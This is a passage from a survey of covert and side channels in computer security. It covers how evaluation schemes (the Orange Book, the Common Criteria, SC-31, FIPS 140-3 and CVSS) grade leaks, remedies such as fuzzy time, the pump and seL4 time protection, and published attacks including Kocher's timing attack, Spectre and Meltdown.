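The Orange Book remained a military standard until the Department of Defense's *Information Assurance (IA)*, a directive dated 24 October 2002, cancelled it along with the older directive that had made its use compulsory throughout the Department. The new directive called for "defense-in-depth", which combines people, procedures and technology.

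The US government's current catalogue of security controls, published by the standards institute NIST, still includes covert channel analysis. An organisation that adopts this control must look for possible storage channels, timing channels or both, and estimate their maximum rates, much as a B2 or B3 developer did. But the control's text, which CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces, does not give an acceptable rate. The control is also not in the catalogue's low, moderate or high baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of different sensitivity, so an organisation that follows only its baseline does not have to look for covert channels.

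## Grading by the attacker's effort: the Common Criteria and later schemes

Evaluators who use the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book, have no official rate to compare a channel with. They mainly ask how much time, skill and equipment an attacker would need to exploit the channel. This approach came partly from Europe, where evaluators already graded each security mechanism by the kind of attacker it could resist.

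### The European and Canadian criteria

In 1991, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom issued the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Evaluators gave each product a level from E0 to E6 for their confidence that it worked correctly, and separately rated the strength of its security mechanisms as basic, medium or high. A basic mechanism stops accidents but not a knowledgeable attacker. A medium one stops attackers with limited opportunities or resources. Defeating a high one takes more expertise, opportunity and resources than is normally practical.

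Canada's 1993 criteria covered covert channels separately. At successive levels, the developer had to analyse the channels, make them auditable and eliminate them. *The covert channel problem* (1996), a review of the field, observed that processes on many systems still communicated through covert channels despite the guidelines in the US, Canadian and European criteria.

The Common Criteria first appeared in 1996. The Common Criteria Project described them in an introductory brochure as combining the best aspects of the existing criteria.

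### Limits without numbers

The Common Criteria contain a catalogue of requirements. An author selects some of them for a type of product, in a document called a protection profile, or for one particular product, in a security target. In Common Criteria (2022), covert channels appear as "illicit information flows", and four of the requirements deal with them:

| Requirement | What the product must do |
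|---|---|
| Limited illicit information flows | Keep certain types of flow below a maximum capacity |
| Partial elimination | Do the same, and prevent certain other types altogether |
| No illicit information flows | Ensure that no such flow gets around a particular policy |
| Monitoring | Monitor certain types of flow when they exceed a maximum capacity |

The author fills in the capacities and the types of flow, which can be storage and timing channels or any categories that suit the product better. The catalogue gives no suggested figures, so a product that limits these flows to 10,000 bits per second and one that limits them to 0.01 bits per second can both meet the first requirement.

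This flexibility lets authors set different limits for satellite images and session keys, for example. But buyers now have to look up the figure and judge whether it protects their data. They also can't assume the strictest requirement is best, because eliminating every illicit flow may leave a product with, in the Common Criteria's words, "less than desired functionality".

### From a separate analysis to one kind of attack

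Older editions of the Common Criteria also specified how thoroughly developers had to search for covert channels. The 2005 edition had seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and required covert channel analysis from EAL5 up. The developer had to search for channels that violated each information flow policy, estimate their worst-case capacity, and describe the worst way to exploit each one. The analysis also had to state its assumptions, such as processor speed and cache size. The evaluator tested part of this analysis and checked that the product met its other requirements, including any capacity limit in the security target.

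EAL5 required only an informal search for channels, while EAL6 and EAL7 required a systematic, repeatable one. The catalogue also described an exhaustive search, with evidence that the developer had tried every possible way of finding channels, but no level required it.

Evaluators using the same edition estimated the capacity of covert channels in bits per second, but they already graded other weaknesses by the effort needed to exploit them. At EAL5, for example, the evaluator had to show that the product resisted attackers with a "moderate" attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires.

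The next major revision, in 2006, dropped the separate family of requirements for covert channel analysis. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2006) says in its foreword that the revision aimed to remove redundant work and activities that contributed little to assurance. This aim applied to the whole revision, so it doesn't show what the editors thought of covert channel analysis in particular.

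Evaluators now consider covert channels as part of general vulnerability analysis. The evaluation methodology in Common Criteria (2022) gives them as an example of bypassing, in which an attacker uses part of a product for a purpose its designers did not intend. The evaluator must decide whether an attacker with a given attack potential could violate the product's security requirements in this way. If the security target contains no policy on information flow, a covert channel may not violate any requirement, in which case the evaluator has no reason to fail the product because of it.

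### Calculating attack potential

The methodology assigns points for five factors and adds them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
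| Access ("window of opportunity") | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

The total determines how capable an attacker has to be, and so which of the five levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5) the product can pass. A product passes a level only if every attack the evaluator finds scores high enough.

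| Total | Attack potential required | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A cache attack that Osvik, Shamir and Tromer published in 2006 shows how the scoring works. It targeted Linux's disk encryption. An ordinary program on the same computer filled the processor's cache with its own data, then triggered encryption by writing to a file on the encrypted disk. Timing the program's reads afterwards revealed which parts of the cache the encryption had used, and these depended on the key. The researchers recovered the full key after 800 writes, which took 65 milliseconds, and three seconds of calculation.

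An evaluator who had discovered this attack before anyone published it might have scored it as follows:

1. **Elapsed time: 7.** This includes finding the weakness and developing the attack as well as running it. The three seconds hardly matter, so the evaluator has to guess how long the research would take. Two months gives 7 points.
2. **Expertise: 6.** One expert who understands both encryption and processors might be enough. If the attack needs a specialist in each, the score is 8.
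3. **Knowledge of the target: 0.** Anyone can read the Linux source code.
4. **Access: 1.** The attacker needs an account on the computer, but for less than a day.
5. **Equipment: 0.** An ordinary computer will do.

The total is 14, which just reaches Moderate, so the product could pass AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4. Almost all of the total comes from the two factors that are hardest to judge. With one month of research instead of two, the total falls to 11, or Enhanced-Basic. With six months and two specialists, it rises to 26, which is Beyond High, so the product would pass at every level.

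Publication changes the score again. A proficient programmer with the paper at hand might reproduce the attack within a week, for a total of 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. That total is rated Basic, so the product now fails at every level. If somebody releases a program that a layman can run the same day, only the point for access remains. In every case, the attack gathers enough data for a 128-bit key in 65 milliseconds, or about 2,000 bits per second. A certificate based on attack potential can therefore become out of date even if the product and the channel do not change. *The public domain* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) drew evaluators' attention to published information as a source of an attacker's knowledge.

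An evaluator may also leave hard attacks out of the report. According to FMV, the defence agency whose certification body oversees evaluations in Sweden, evaluators need to report only the remaining vulnerabilities that are one category above the level they tested. A report for AVA_VAN.2 covers vulnerabilities that require Enhanced-Basic attack potential to exploit but can omit those that require Moderate. Under the Orange Book, by contrast, the developer of a B2 system had to document every storage channel found, however hard it was to use.

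FMV's *Scheme Note 11* pointed out that an earlier edition described the two highest levels, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, identically except for the attacker's potential, and that the methodology had no instructions for AVA_VAN.5. FMV told evaluators to follow the instructions for AVA_VAN.4 and assume a stronger attacker.

Attack potential has an important advantage over a rate because it applies to side channels as well as covert channels, and it accounts for obstacles such as secret designs and limited access, which a capacity calculation leaves out. However, two competent evaluators can reach different grades for the same attack.

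### The edition in force

The 2022 edition contains both approaches. Authors can limit a channel's capacity through the four requirements on illicit flows, and evaluators grade its exploitability by attack potential. The edition does not restore the separate covert channel analysis. Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects both the criteria and the methodology.

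Most new Common Criteria evaluations have had to use the 2022 edition since July 2024, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the testing laboratory atsec. Evaluations that follow a protection profile exactly, with nothing added, may use the previous edition until the end of 2026. Evaluations under the 2022 edition may rely on older protection profiles until the end of 2027.

European law also uses attack potential. The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, uses the Common Criteria and their methodology (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026). An EUCC certificate at the "substantial" level corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and one at the "high" level to AVA_VAN.3 or above.

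### SC-31: a measurement without a verdict

The covert channel analysis in the US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, has the number SC-31. Besides the basic search and estimate, CSF Tools lists three optional enhancements:

- Test some of the channels to find out which ones an attacker can exploit.
- Reduce the maximum rate to a value that the organisation chooses.
- Measure the rate of selected channels in the system's normal working environment.

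A channel measured in normal use can be much slower than the basic estimate, because other users' activity slows it down. An organisation that relies on a measurement from a busy system may underestimate what an attacker can do when the system is quiet, such as at night.

NIST's guidance recommends the analysis for multilevel systems and for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks. But no standard baseline includes the basic control or its enhancements, and the separate baselines for industrial equipment omit them too.

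### Pass or fail for cryptographic modules

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. It covers "non-invasive" attacks, in which an attacker measures a module's timing, power use or radio emissions without opening it. The international standard ISO/IEC 17825 describes how to test for such leaks.

In its main statistical test, a laboratory records the module's power use many times, with the same input in one group of recordings and random inputs in the other. If the two groups differ at some moment in the computation, the power use depends on the data. The laboratory compares them with Welch's *t*-test:

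*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average power readings of the two groups at that moment, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of recordings. The 2016 edition set the threshold at 4.5 in either direction.

The result depends heavily on how many recordings the laboratory makes. If the averages differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation, *t* is 2.5 with 5,000 recordings in each group and the module passes, but with 50,000 in each group *t* is 7.9 and the same module fails. A pass means only that the laboratory did not detect a leak with that number of recordings, and an attacker who collects more might still find one. A failure doesn't show that anyone could recover the key, or how long it would take.

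In 2019, Whitnall and Oswald found serious statistical problems with the 2016 edition and questioned whether a test that only detects leakage can establish that a device is secure. Modules could at first obtain FIPS 140-3 certificates without passing even this test, because NIST had not approved any test metrics when it published its supplement on non-invasive attacks in 2020.

### CVSS, Spectre and Meltdown

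Most organisations learn of leaks from a list of software and hardware flaws, each scored from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3, an assessor chooses from fixed answers about where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to act. Further answers describe the damage, including the loss of confidentiality.

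The US National Vulnerability Database gave 5.6, or "medium", to both original variants of Spectre and to Meltdown, a related attack that reads the operating system's memory. The answers were identical. The attacker has to run code on the machine with low privileges, the attack is complex, no user has to help, and the damage crosses a security boundary. The loss of confidentiality is high, but the attack alters and disables nothing. Each answer has a number attached, and these give

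exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

impact ≈ 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) ≈ 3.99

score = 1.08 × (1.15 + 3.99) ≈ 5.55,

which CVSS rounds up to 5.6. The 0.44 stands for a complex attack. If the assessor had called the attack simple, the number would have been 0.77 and the score 6.5.

The calculation does not include the rate at which data leaks. The Meltdown paper reports reading memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, while the first published Spectre code read about 10, yet both received the same score. The amount of data can affect the score, because the assessor can choose a low loss of confidentiality if the attacker gets only limited information.

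Other versions of CVSS also do not measure how fast information leaks. *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and Its Applicability to Federal Agency Systems*, a guide to an early version, includes metrics for access complexity and confidentiality impact but none for speed. Version 4, published in 2023, adds new groups of metrics but no measure of leak rate.

### One channel under every scheme

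The inode table channel in Secure Xenix, which carries about 48 bits per second, shows how far these grades can diverge. Suppose it can leak a 64-bit encryption key, which the security policy forbids, and engineers then slow it to 0.05 bit per second.

| Scheme | At 48 bits per second | At 0.05 bit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Not "high", but above the acceptable rate; slow it down if possible and be able to audit it | Ignore it |
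| Common Criteria, capacity limit | Pass only if the author's limit is at least 48 | Pass if the limit is at least 0.05 |
| Common Criteria, attack potential | 5 points, Basic: fail at every level | The same |
| SC-31 | Record the rate; no verdict unless the organisation has set a limit | The same, with the lower rate |
| ISO/IEC 17825 | Does not apply, because the operating system is not a cryptographic module | The same |
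| CVSS version 3 | 2.8 or 5.0, for a low or high loss of confidentiality | The same |

The 5 points assume a proficient programmer who needs a week to write the two programs, uses public manuals and an ordinary computer, and has access for less than a day. The CVSS scores assume that a user with a high clearance has to run the Trojan horse.

Slowing the channel satisfies the Orange Book but hardly protects the key, which now leaks in 21 minutes instead of just over a second. The attack potential stays at 5 because either time is negligible compared with the week of programming. A one-megabyte file, however, would take about five years to leak at the slower rate. This gives 19 points for time and 10 for access, and raises the total to 32, or Beyond High. Evaluators who grade by effort can thus give the same channel different grades for different secrets, if they know which secret the attacker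 wants.

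## Closing, slowing and auditing a channel

A developer who has measured a covert channel can close it, slow it down, or leave it open and record its use. The Orange Book's guideline linked this choice to the channel's rate. In practice, the efficiency lost by closing or slowing the channel matters at least as much, since most channels exist only because programs share resources, and sharing makes the computer efficient.

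### Fixed shares

A channel that works by using up a resource disappears if each security level has a fixed share of that resource. Suppose a file table has 400 entries and each of four levels gets 100. A Top Secret program can then fill only its own level's entries, and a Secret program can't detect that. But a Secret program gets an error once its level's 100 entries are in use, even if the other 300 are free.

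How much dividing a resource by level slows the system depends on the resource. The National Computer Security Center found that Unix could divide the names of message queues and similar objects without much loss of performance, whereas dividing memory could slow the system significantly. The leak through billing that Lampson described is also easy to close by keeping separate accounts for each level.

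For processor time, the system gives each level fixed slots in a repeating schedule, some of which go unused. Proctor and Neumann suggested two ways to recover some of the waste:

- **Delayed allocation.** A higher level may borrow whatever a lower level isn't using, and the lower level can take it back at any time. The lower level must not be able to tell whether anyone had borrowed it. If reclaiming borrowed memory takes 50 milliseconds, for example, the system must also take 50 milliseconds to hand over memory that was free all along.
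- **Manual allocation.** The system changes the shares only in response to something a Trojan horse cannot fake, such as a person logging in over a protected connection to the TCB. Each level might get processor time in proportion to the number of people working at it.

Both are usually less efficient than letting programs compete freely. Delayed allocation also means that a busy low level can take all the processor time, leaving none for the higher levels. Guaranteeing the higher levels some time prevents this but wastes more of the processor.

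File locks need a different remedy. If a high-level program locks a low-level file while reading it, any low-level program that tries to write to the file can detect the reader. The high-level program can instead read without a lock, check whether the file changed in the meantime, and start again if it did. If the file is long and changes often, the program may never finish reading it.

### Delays and random numbers

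A delay does the least harm where ordinary programs rarely encounter it. For example, a table seldom fills up unless somebody is filling it deliberately, so the developer can delay only the error message that reports a full table.

The inode table channel in Secure Xenix carries about 48 bits per second. By the Tsai-Gligor formula, a delay of just under two seconds on every failed attempt to open a file is enough to slow it to 1 bit per second, because half the bits cause a failure and the average bit then takes one second. But a sender can trigger the delay less often by choosing a code with few failures. Millen's equation, which allows for such codes, gives a capacity of 2.5 bits per second with the same delay. Reducing the capacity to 1 bit per second requires a delay of about 6.3 seconds, which also applies to an honest user who finds the table full.

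The developer also has to decide where in the code to put the delay. The Unix operation "creat", which creates a file, returns the same error for two different channels, so the error does not show which one is in use. A delay in the internal functions that manage each resource covers every route to the channel, but it has to be long enough for the fastest route, so it holds up the slower ones more than necessary. The National Computer Security Center advised making the delays adjustable, because the same channel runs faster on a faster machine.

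Delays are unsuitable for a channel that programs use in normal operation, such as process numbering. Most systems number new processes in order, so the receiver can create two processes and compare their numbers. If the numbers are consecutive, the sender created no process in between, which stands for a 0, and a gap stands for a 1. Choosing unused numbers at random reduces this channel from as much as 500 bits per second to almost nothing, with negligible overhead, if there are enough numbers to choose from.

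Randomness does little harm here because honest programs can use whichever number they get. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database where it slows honest users down. The database keeps copies of low-level data at higher levels, and a low-level user's update succeeds only if everyone who holds a copy agrees. A high-level Trojan horse can veto an update to send a 1 or accept it to send a 0. The system could hide these signals by adding random vetoes. With 13 other users, each vetoing 5 percent of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to 0.33, and an honest user needs about two attempts for each update. If each vetoes 20 percent of the time, the capacity falls to 0.03 bit, but an honest user needs 28 attempts.

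Slowing each channel also gives less protection when an attacker can use many at once. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) points out that an attacker who shares several processors with a victim in a cloud data centre can multiply a low leak rate by the number of processors.

### Fuzzy time

The channel through a shared memory bus was much faster than those through system tables. Gray describes how it works in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*. In each millisecond, the high-level program sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests or a 0 by making none. The low-level program makes requests constantly and counts how many of them the bus completes. The channel carries 1,000 bits per second.

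Neither delays on error messages nor random process numbers affect this channel. But the receiver needs a clock to measure how fast its requests are served, so Hu's (1992) method, fuzzy time, makes every clock that a program can read inaccurate. He developed it at Digital Equipment Corporation for the VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines on one computer and was meant to reach class A1.

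Even with the clock display removed, a program can tell the time from regular events, such as the disk reporting that it has finished a task. The kernel therefore holds back all such events and delivers them together at the next tick of a random clock. Ticks come 1 to 19 milliseconds apart, and those that deliver incoming events are 20 milliseconds apart on average. The kernel also rounds the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second. The receiver gets about 50 signals a second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own random clock, so the sender doesn't know when the receiver's ticks occur and cannot time its signals to match.

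Fuzzy time's processor overhead was only 5 to 6 percent in tests with several programs running. Gray objected that these tests measured how much work the system completed rather than how long a user waited for an answer. Every disk request waits for a tick on the way out and back, which could slow a database noticeably. Fuzzy time also rules out programs that need an accurate clock, such as those that control machinery. The random clock needed so much random data that the designers had to accept a lower-quality generator, and an attacker who could predict the generator's output would undo much of the protection.

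Hu reported that the bus channel carried less than 10 bits per second under fuzzy time. Gray learned from the developers that this figure came from an attack they had written and tested themselves, so a better attack might be faster. Hu and Gray both tried to calculate the channel's capacity and found the problem intractable. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy time system with the VAX kernel's average interval and found a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second. His result comes from a model, not the machine itself, but it is a good reason not to treat 10 as a limit. Even 10 bits per second is ten times the rate the Orange Book called acceptable.

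Gray proposed a way to slow the bus channel by an amount he could calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit determines whether the processors compete for the bus as usual or take turns in fixed slots. If they always compete, the channel carries just under 700 bits per second, and its capacity is almost proportional to the share of time they spend competing. Reducing it to 10 bits per second would require fixed slots about 98.5 percent of the time. During that time, each processor on an eight-processor machine gets at most an eighth of the bus, even if the others are idle. The method also needs special hardware and does nothing about other channels, whereas fuzzy time needs only ordinary software and slows every timing channel.

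Cloud computing later revived interest in fuzzy time. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) considered it for Xen, a widely used program for running virtual machines. They noted that it had been unclear whether fuzzy time would work on x86 processors, which have a built-in counter that programs can use as a very precise clock.

### The pump

Some leaks come from messages that the system needs. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a payroll in which a low-level program tells a high-level program to calculate an employee's pay and then resets the week's hours to zero. The low-level program should wait for confirmation before the reset, but a Trojan horse at the high level could send it information by varying how long the confirmation takes.

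One way to close the channel is to send the low-level program an empty reply immediately and keep old versions of the hours for the high-level program to read. But if the original message gets lost, or the system deletes the old version to save space, the employee's pay is wrong and the low-level program receives no notice of the error.

Kang and Moskowitz designed the pump at the US Naval Research Laboratory to keep the confirmations while blurring their timing. It sits between the two levels:

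1. The low-level program sends a message, which the pump stores in a buffer.
2. The pump acknowledges the message after a random delay. The average delay follows the high-level program's recent response times.
3. The pump delivers the message and deletes its copy when the high-level program confirms receipt.

The delay has to follow the high-level program's speed because the buffer would otherwise fill up whenever messages arrived faster than that program could accept them. Some information about the high level therefore always leaks. In return, acknowledgements take no longer on average than they would without the pump, as long as no Trojan horse is active.

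The remaining capacity depends on how the designer sets the pump. Without the pump, a high-level program that can answer in either 1 or 2 milliseconds can send about 690 bits per second, by the same calculation as for the processor queue. If the pump averages the last 30 response times, one late answer changes the average by only a thirtieth of a millisecond, which is lost in the random delays. The sender can still send one bit by answering quickly or slowly 30 times in a row. That takes 45 milliseconds on average, so this method carries at most 22 bits per second, and less after accounting for the receiver's errors. As with Hu's test, a cleverer method might do better.

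Averaging over more responses slows the leak further, but the pump then adapts more slowly when the high-level program speeds up or slows down for legitimate reasons. Moskowitz and Kang also considered the pump useful under their small message criterion, because it makes even a short message hard to send quickly. With the settings in this example, though, a four-digit code might still leak within a few seconds.

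### What an audit can show

Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on the fear of discovery to deter people from using it. This works only if the records show every use of the channel and who was involved, without incriminating honest users. The National Computer Security Center explained why that is difficult.

Audit records can show that somebody used a channel, and roughly how fast, but generally not what they sent. A Trojan horse can encrypt the data first, which makes it look like noise, so a site that discovers a leak may never learn which secrets it lost. An investigator can be sure that a signal is meaningless only if it is all 0s or all 1s.

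An auditor may also be unable to tell who sent the data. In the file table channel, the sender and the receiver can both use "create". A failed operation identifies the receiver, but a successful one could come from the sender, a receiver reading a 0, or a user who just wanted a new file. Ordinary audit records contain the user, the file, the operation and its result, but not the internal variable that the operation changed or revealed.

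Adding the variable to the record helps, but many operations affect several variables at once. An attacker can exploit this by spreading a message over several channels, so that each seems to carry only a constant stream of 0s or 1s. Shieh and Gligor found ways to handle these problems for the storage channels of Secure Xenix, but they require keeping more information.

The fastest timing channels of the early 1990s were among the hardest to audit because they left no events to log. Gray explains that the VAX security kernel checks a program's rights when the program opens a file, then lets it use the memory directly. A program that floods the bus afterwards makes no further requests to the kernel. Recording every memory access would slow the machine far more than the leak could justify.

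### One-way links and single-level processors

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by giving each level its own hardware, but people at the high level still need low-level data. A data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, can supply it. The link is typically an optical fibre with a light source at the low end and a detector at the high end, so a Trojan horse on the high side cannot send anything back through it.

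With a diode, as with the empty reply in the payroll example, the sender never learns whether its data arrived. Most network protocols depend on acknowledgements, so a computer on each side of the diode has to imitate the machine on the other side. Repeating data or adding error-correcting codes makes losses rarer but can't rule them out. A site that can tolerate an occasional lost file should prefer a diode, while one that needs confirmation has to accept something like the pump, with its small leak.

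Proctor and Neumann's single-level processors would share only simple devices, most importantly a special disk drive. The drive has a separate cable for each level and serves the levels on a timetable that only an operator can change. Within each period, it serves the lowest permitted level first and moves to the next level up when there are no more requests. Before the period ends, it returns the arm to a fixed position, and it refuses any request that would make it late. The next period therefore starts the same way whatever the high level has done, which closes the disk-arm channel.

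Most work would still use ordinary disks. The shared drive would hold copies of low-level files for high-level processors to read, so people at higher levels would see new versions after a delay. A shared network cable could carry each level's traffic on its own radio frequency band. Encrypting the traffic wouldn't be enough, because a low-level user could still see how busy the network was.

Proctor and Neumann proposed grouping levels that exactly the same users may see, to avoid needing a processor for every level. Programs in the same group can leak data to each other, but only users who are already allowed to read that data can receive it. Three clearances, none of which dominates another, produce at most seven groups. The number can double with each further clearance, so the design suits organisations with many levels but few kinds of user.

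### Time protection in seL4

Most organisations went on sharing processors, and the shared caches in modern ones created new timing channels. In 2019, Ge, Yarom and colleagues described time protection, a version of fixed shares for this hidden hardware, and built it into the seL4 kernel. It combines several measures:

- The kernel divides the large shared cache by choosing which memory each partition gets. An address determines where in the cache its data can go, so partitions with suitably chosen addresses never compete for the same place.
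- Each partition has its own copy of the kernel's code. With a single copy, one partition could find out which parts another had recently used by timing its own system calls.
- The kernel clears the small caches and other records of recent activity that it can't divide, every time it switches partitions.
- Clearing a cache takes longer if the program has changed more data. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition.

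Each partition therefore has less cache and starts every turn with part of it empty. The kernel also needs the processor to provide a way to clear everything, which many processors do not. Wistoff and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and UNSW Sydney, tested clearing on an open-source RISC-V processor and found that software alone cleared too little and took too long. Adding one instruction to the hardware closed all five channels they tested. In 2022, they reported that a version of this instruction, called fence.t, reduced performance by about 2 percent.

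That processor was simple and executed instructions in order. Faster processors rearrange instructions and store much more information about past activity. In 2024, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini adapted the instruction for the OpenC910, a processor of this faster kind, and measured a slowdown of 1 percent. These slowdowns are smaller than that of fuzzy time, and the method removes the stored traces of one program's activity instead of making them harder to read. But a slowdown measured on one research processor may not apply to commercial chips, which would need the instruction or an equivalent built in.

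Time protection works for hardware that the partitions take turns using, or that the kernel can divide between them. It does not close the channel through a memory bus that several processor cores use at once, because a bus stores nothing to clear and the kernel cannot divide its capacity without help from the hardware. Until processors offer that help, the reliable remedy is still to run only one security level at a time.

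## Side channels in shared processors and encrypted traffic

Most remedies for covert channels restrict programs designed to leak. Side channels come from programs that are not designed to leak but do so because their running time and memory use often depend on the secrets they handle.

### Timing a secret exponent

In 1996, Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, explained how to recover an entire secret key from the time a computer takes to use it. Several encryption systems, including RSA, raise a number *y* to a secret power *x* and keep the remainder after dividing by a public number *n*. A simple program goes through the bits of *x* in order. It squares its result before each new bit, and it multiplies by *y* only if the bit is 1. If *x* is 11, or 1011 in binary, the steps are:

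| Bit | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply | *y* |
| 0 | Square | *y*² |
| 1 | Square, multiply | *y*⁵ |
| 1 | Square, multiply | *y*¹¹ |

If every operation took exactly one millisecond, this exponent would take six milliseconds, and so would 1101 and 1110. The total time would therefore reveal only how many 1s the exponent contains.

Kocher's attack can find individual bits because some numbers take longer to multiply than others. Suppose the attacker knows *y*, *n* and the first bit, and wants the second. The program multiplies *y*² by *y* only if that bit is 1. The attacker can calculate which values of *y* would make this multiplication slow. If the program also takes longer on average for those values, the bit is probably 1. The attacker can then use the same recorded times to find the third bit, and so on.

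The rest of the computation acts as noise. In Kocher's test on a 120-MHz Pentium, one multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, give or take 12, and a complete exponentiation took about 420,000. The attacker subtracts the predicted time for each guess from the recorded times. A correct guess reduces the variation that remains, while a wrong one increases it. With 250 recorded times, Kocher calculated that the correct guess would leave less variation than a wrong one 84 percent of the time, and he measured 88.5 percent. (He counted 2,450 comparisons, but 20 groups of recordings at 127 positions make 2,540, which would lower the measured rate to 85 percent.) An attacker can also detect a wrong bit and go back to correct it, because later predictions stop fitting the recorded times.

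Random delays are a poor defence, since the number of recordings the attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker needs 1,000 recordings to break a system whose times vary by 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay that varies by a second raises this to 10 million, which he did not consider a comfortable margin. A delay that varies that much would also have to average several seconds.

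Kocher preferred blinding, in which the program multiplies *y* by a secret random number and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which numbers the program is multiplying, so cannot predict which steps are slow. Blinding adds about four operations to the roughly 350 in Kocher's test. It adds less overhead than most remedies for covert channels because the program's author wants to stop the leak, whereas the author of a Trojan horse would leave the blinding out.

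### What a shared cache reveals

An attacker who shares a processor with the victim can also learn which parts of memory the victim used. The cache stores data in lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes, and reading a line from the cache is much faster than fetching it from main memory. If the two programs share a library, the attacker can pick a line of it that is not in the cache, wait while the victim runs, and then read that line. A fast read means that the victim has used it. If the programs share no memory, the attacker can fill the cache instead, as Osvik, Shamir and Tromer did in their attack on Linux's disk encryption.

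A memory address can reveal a secret if the program uses the secret to choose the address. For example, an encryption program may use a secret byte to pick one of 256 table entries of 4 bytes each. The table fills 16 cache lines of 64 bytes, so an attacker who learns which line the program read learns 4 of the byte's 8 bits. The attacker has to combine many such observations to get the whole key.

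Programmers can prevent such leaks with constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This is practical for encryption, which involves a small amount of code that specialists write. It is much harder for a word processor or a database, because almost everything the program does depends on the user's data.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Constant-time code protects a secret only if the processor does nothing with the secret beyond what the program specifies. But while modern processors wait for slow data to arrive, they predict which instructions will come next and start running them. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data those instructions loaded stays in the cache.

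Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, exploited a processor's predictions about what a program will do next to read a victim's memory. For example, a program may accept a list position from an outsider and check that it lies within the list before reading the entry. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will succeed. If the attacker then asks for a position far outside the list, the processor briefly reads whatever is stored there, perhaps part of a password, and uses that value to choose another address to load. It soon discards both steps, but the data from the second address remains in the cache, and the attacker can work out the secret from which address was loaded.

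Meltdown, which became public at the same time, does not need a victim program with suitable code. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues found in *Meltdown* that certain processors, most of them Intel's, were slightly too late in stopping a program from reading the kernel's memory. The next few instructions had already used the forbidden data and left a trace in the cache. Operating systems usually made all or most of the computer's memory reachable through the kernel, so an ordinary program could read other users' data too.

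Researchers have struggled to describe these attacks in the old terms. Kocher and colleagues write in their abstract that the data leaks through a side channel, but later describe the victim's instructions as a covert channel transmitter. *Restricting Control Flow During Speculative Execution with Venkman* (2019) describes the attacker as using a side channel "as a covert channel". *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) compares the victim's misdirected code to a "confused deputy", a term for an honest program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Lipp and colleagues call a channel covert if the attacker controls both the part that causes the effect and the part that measures it.

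By that test Meltdown uses a covert channel, but an unusual one, because the same program is both sender and receiver. The processor has already given that program the kernel's secret, but in a computation that it is about to discard. The cache carries the secret from that computation into one that the processor will keep. Kemmerer's method lets an analyst dismiss cases where the sender and receiver are the same, and an analyst who looked only for signals between two processes could miss this channel.

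The National Computer Security Center's definition avoids the difficulty because it depends only on whether the policy forbids the communication. To choose a defence, however, engineers also need to know who is cooperating. For example, checking software for Trojan horses does not stop Spectre, and constant-time code does not stop Meltdown, which can read a key regardless of what the program that owns it is doing.

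*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) calls transient execution attacks a small step beyond 70 years of hardware security research, including Lampson's work on confinement. Lipp and colleagues thought Meltdown changed the situation entirely. Earlier cache attacks showed which 64-byte line a victim had used, whereas Meltdown could read any single bit. Their view is justified because, although the cache channel was old, the attacker could now choose which secret to send through it.

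Spectre and Meltdown leaked data at widely varying speeds in the original work. Google's security research team, Project Zero, used Spectre to read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second after a four-second startup. Meltdown reached 582 kilobytes per second on one processor when the data was already in the nearest cache. When the data was not in any cache, Meltdown read less than 10 bytes per second on most machines, until Lipp and colleagues improved the method and reached 3.2 kilobytes per second.

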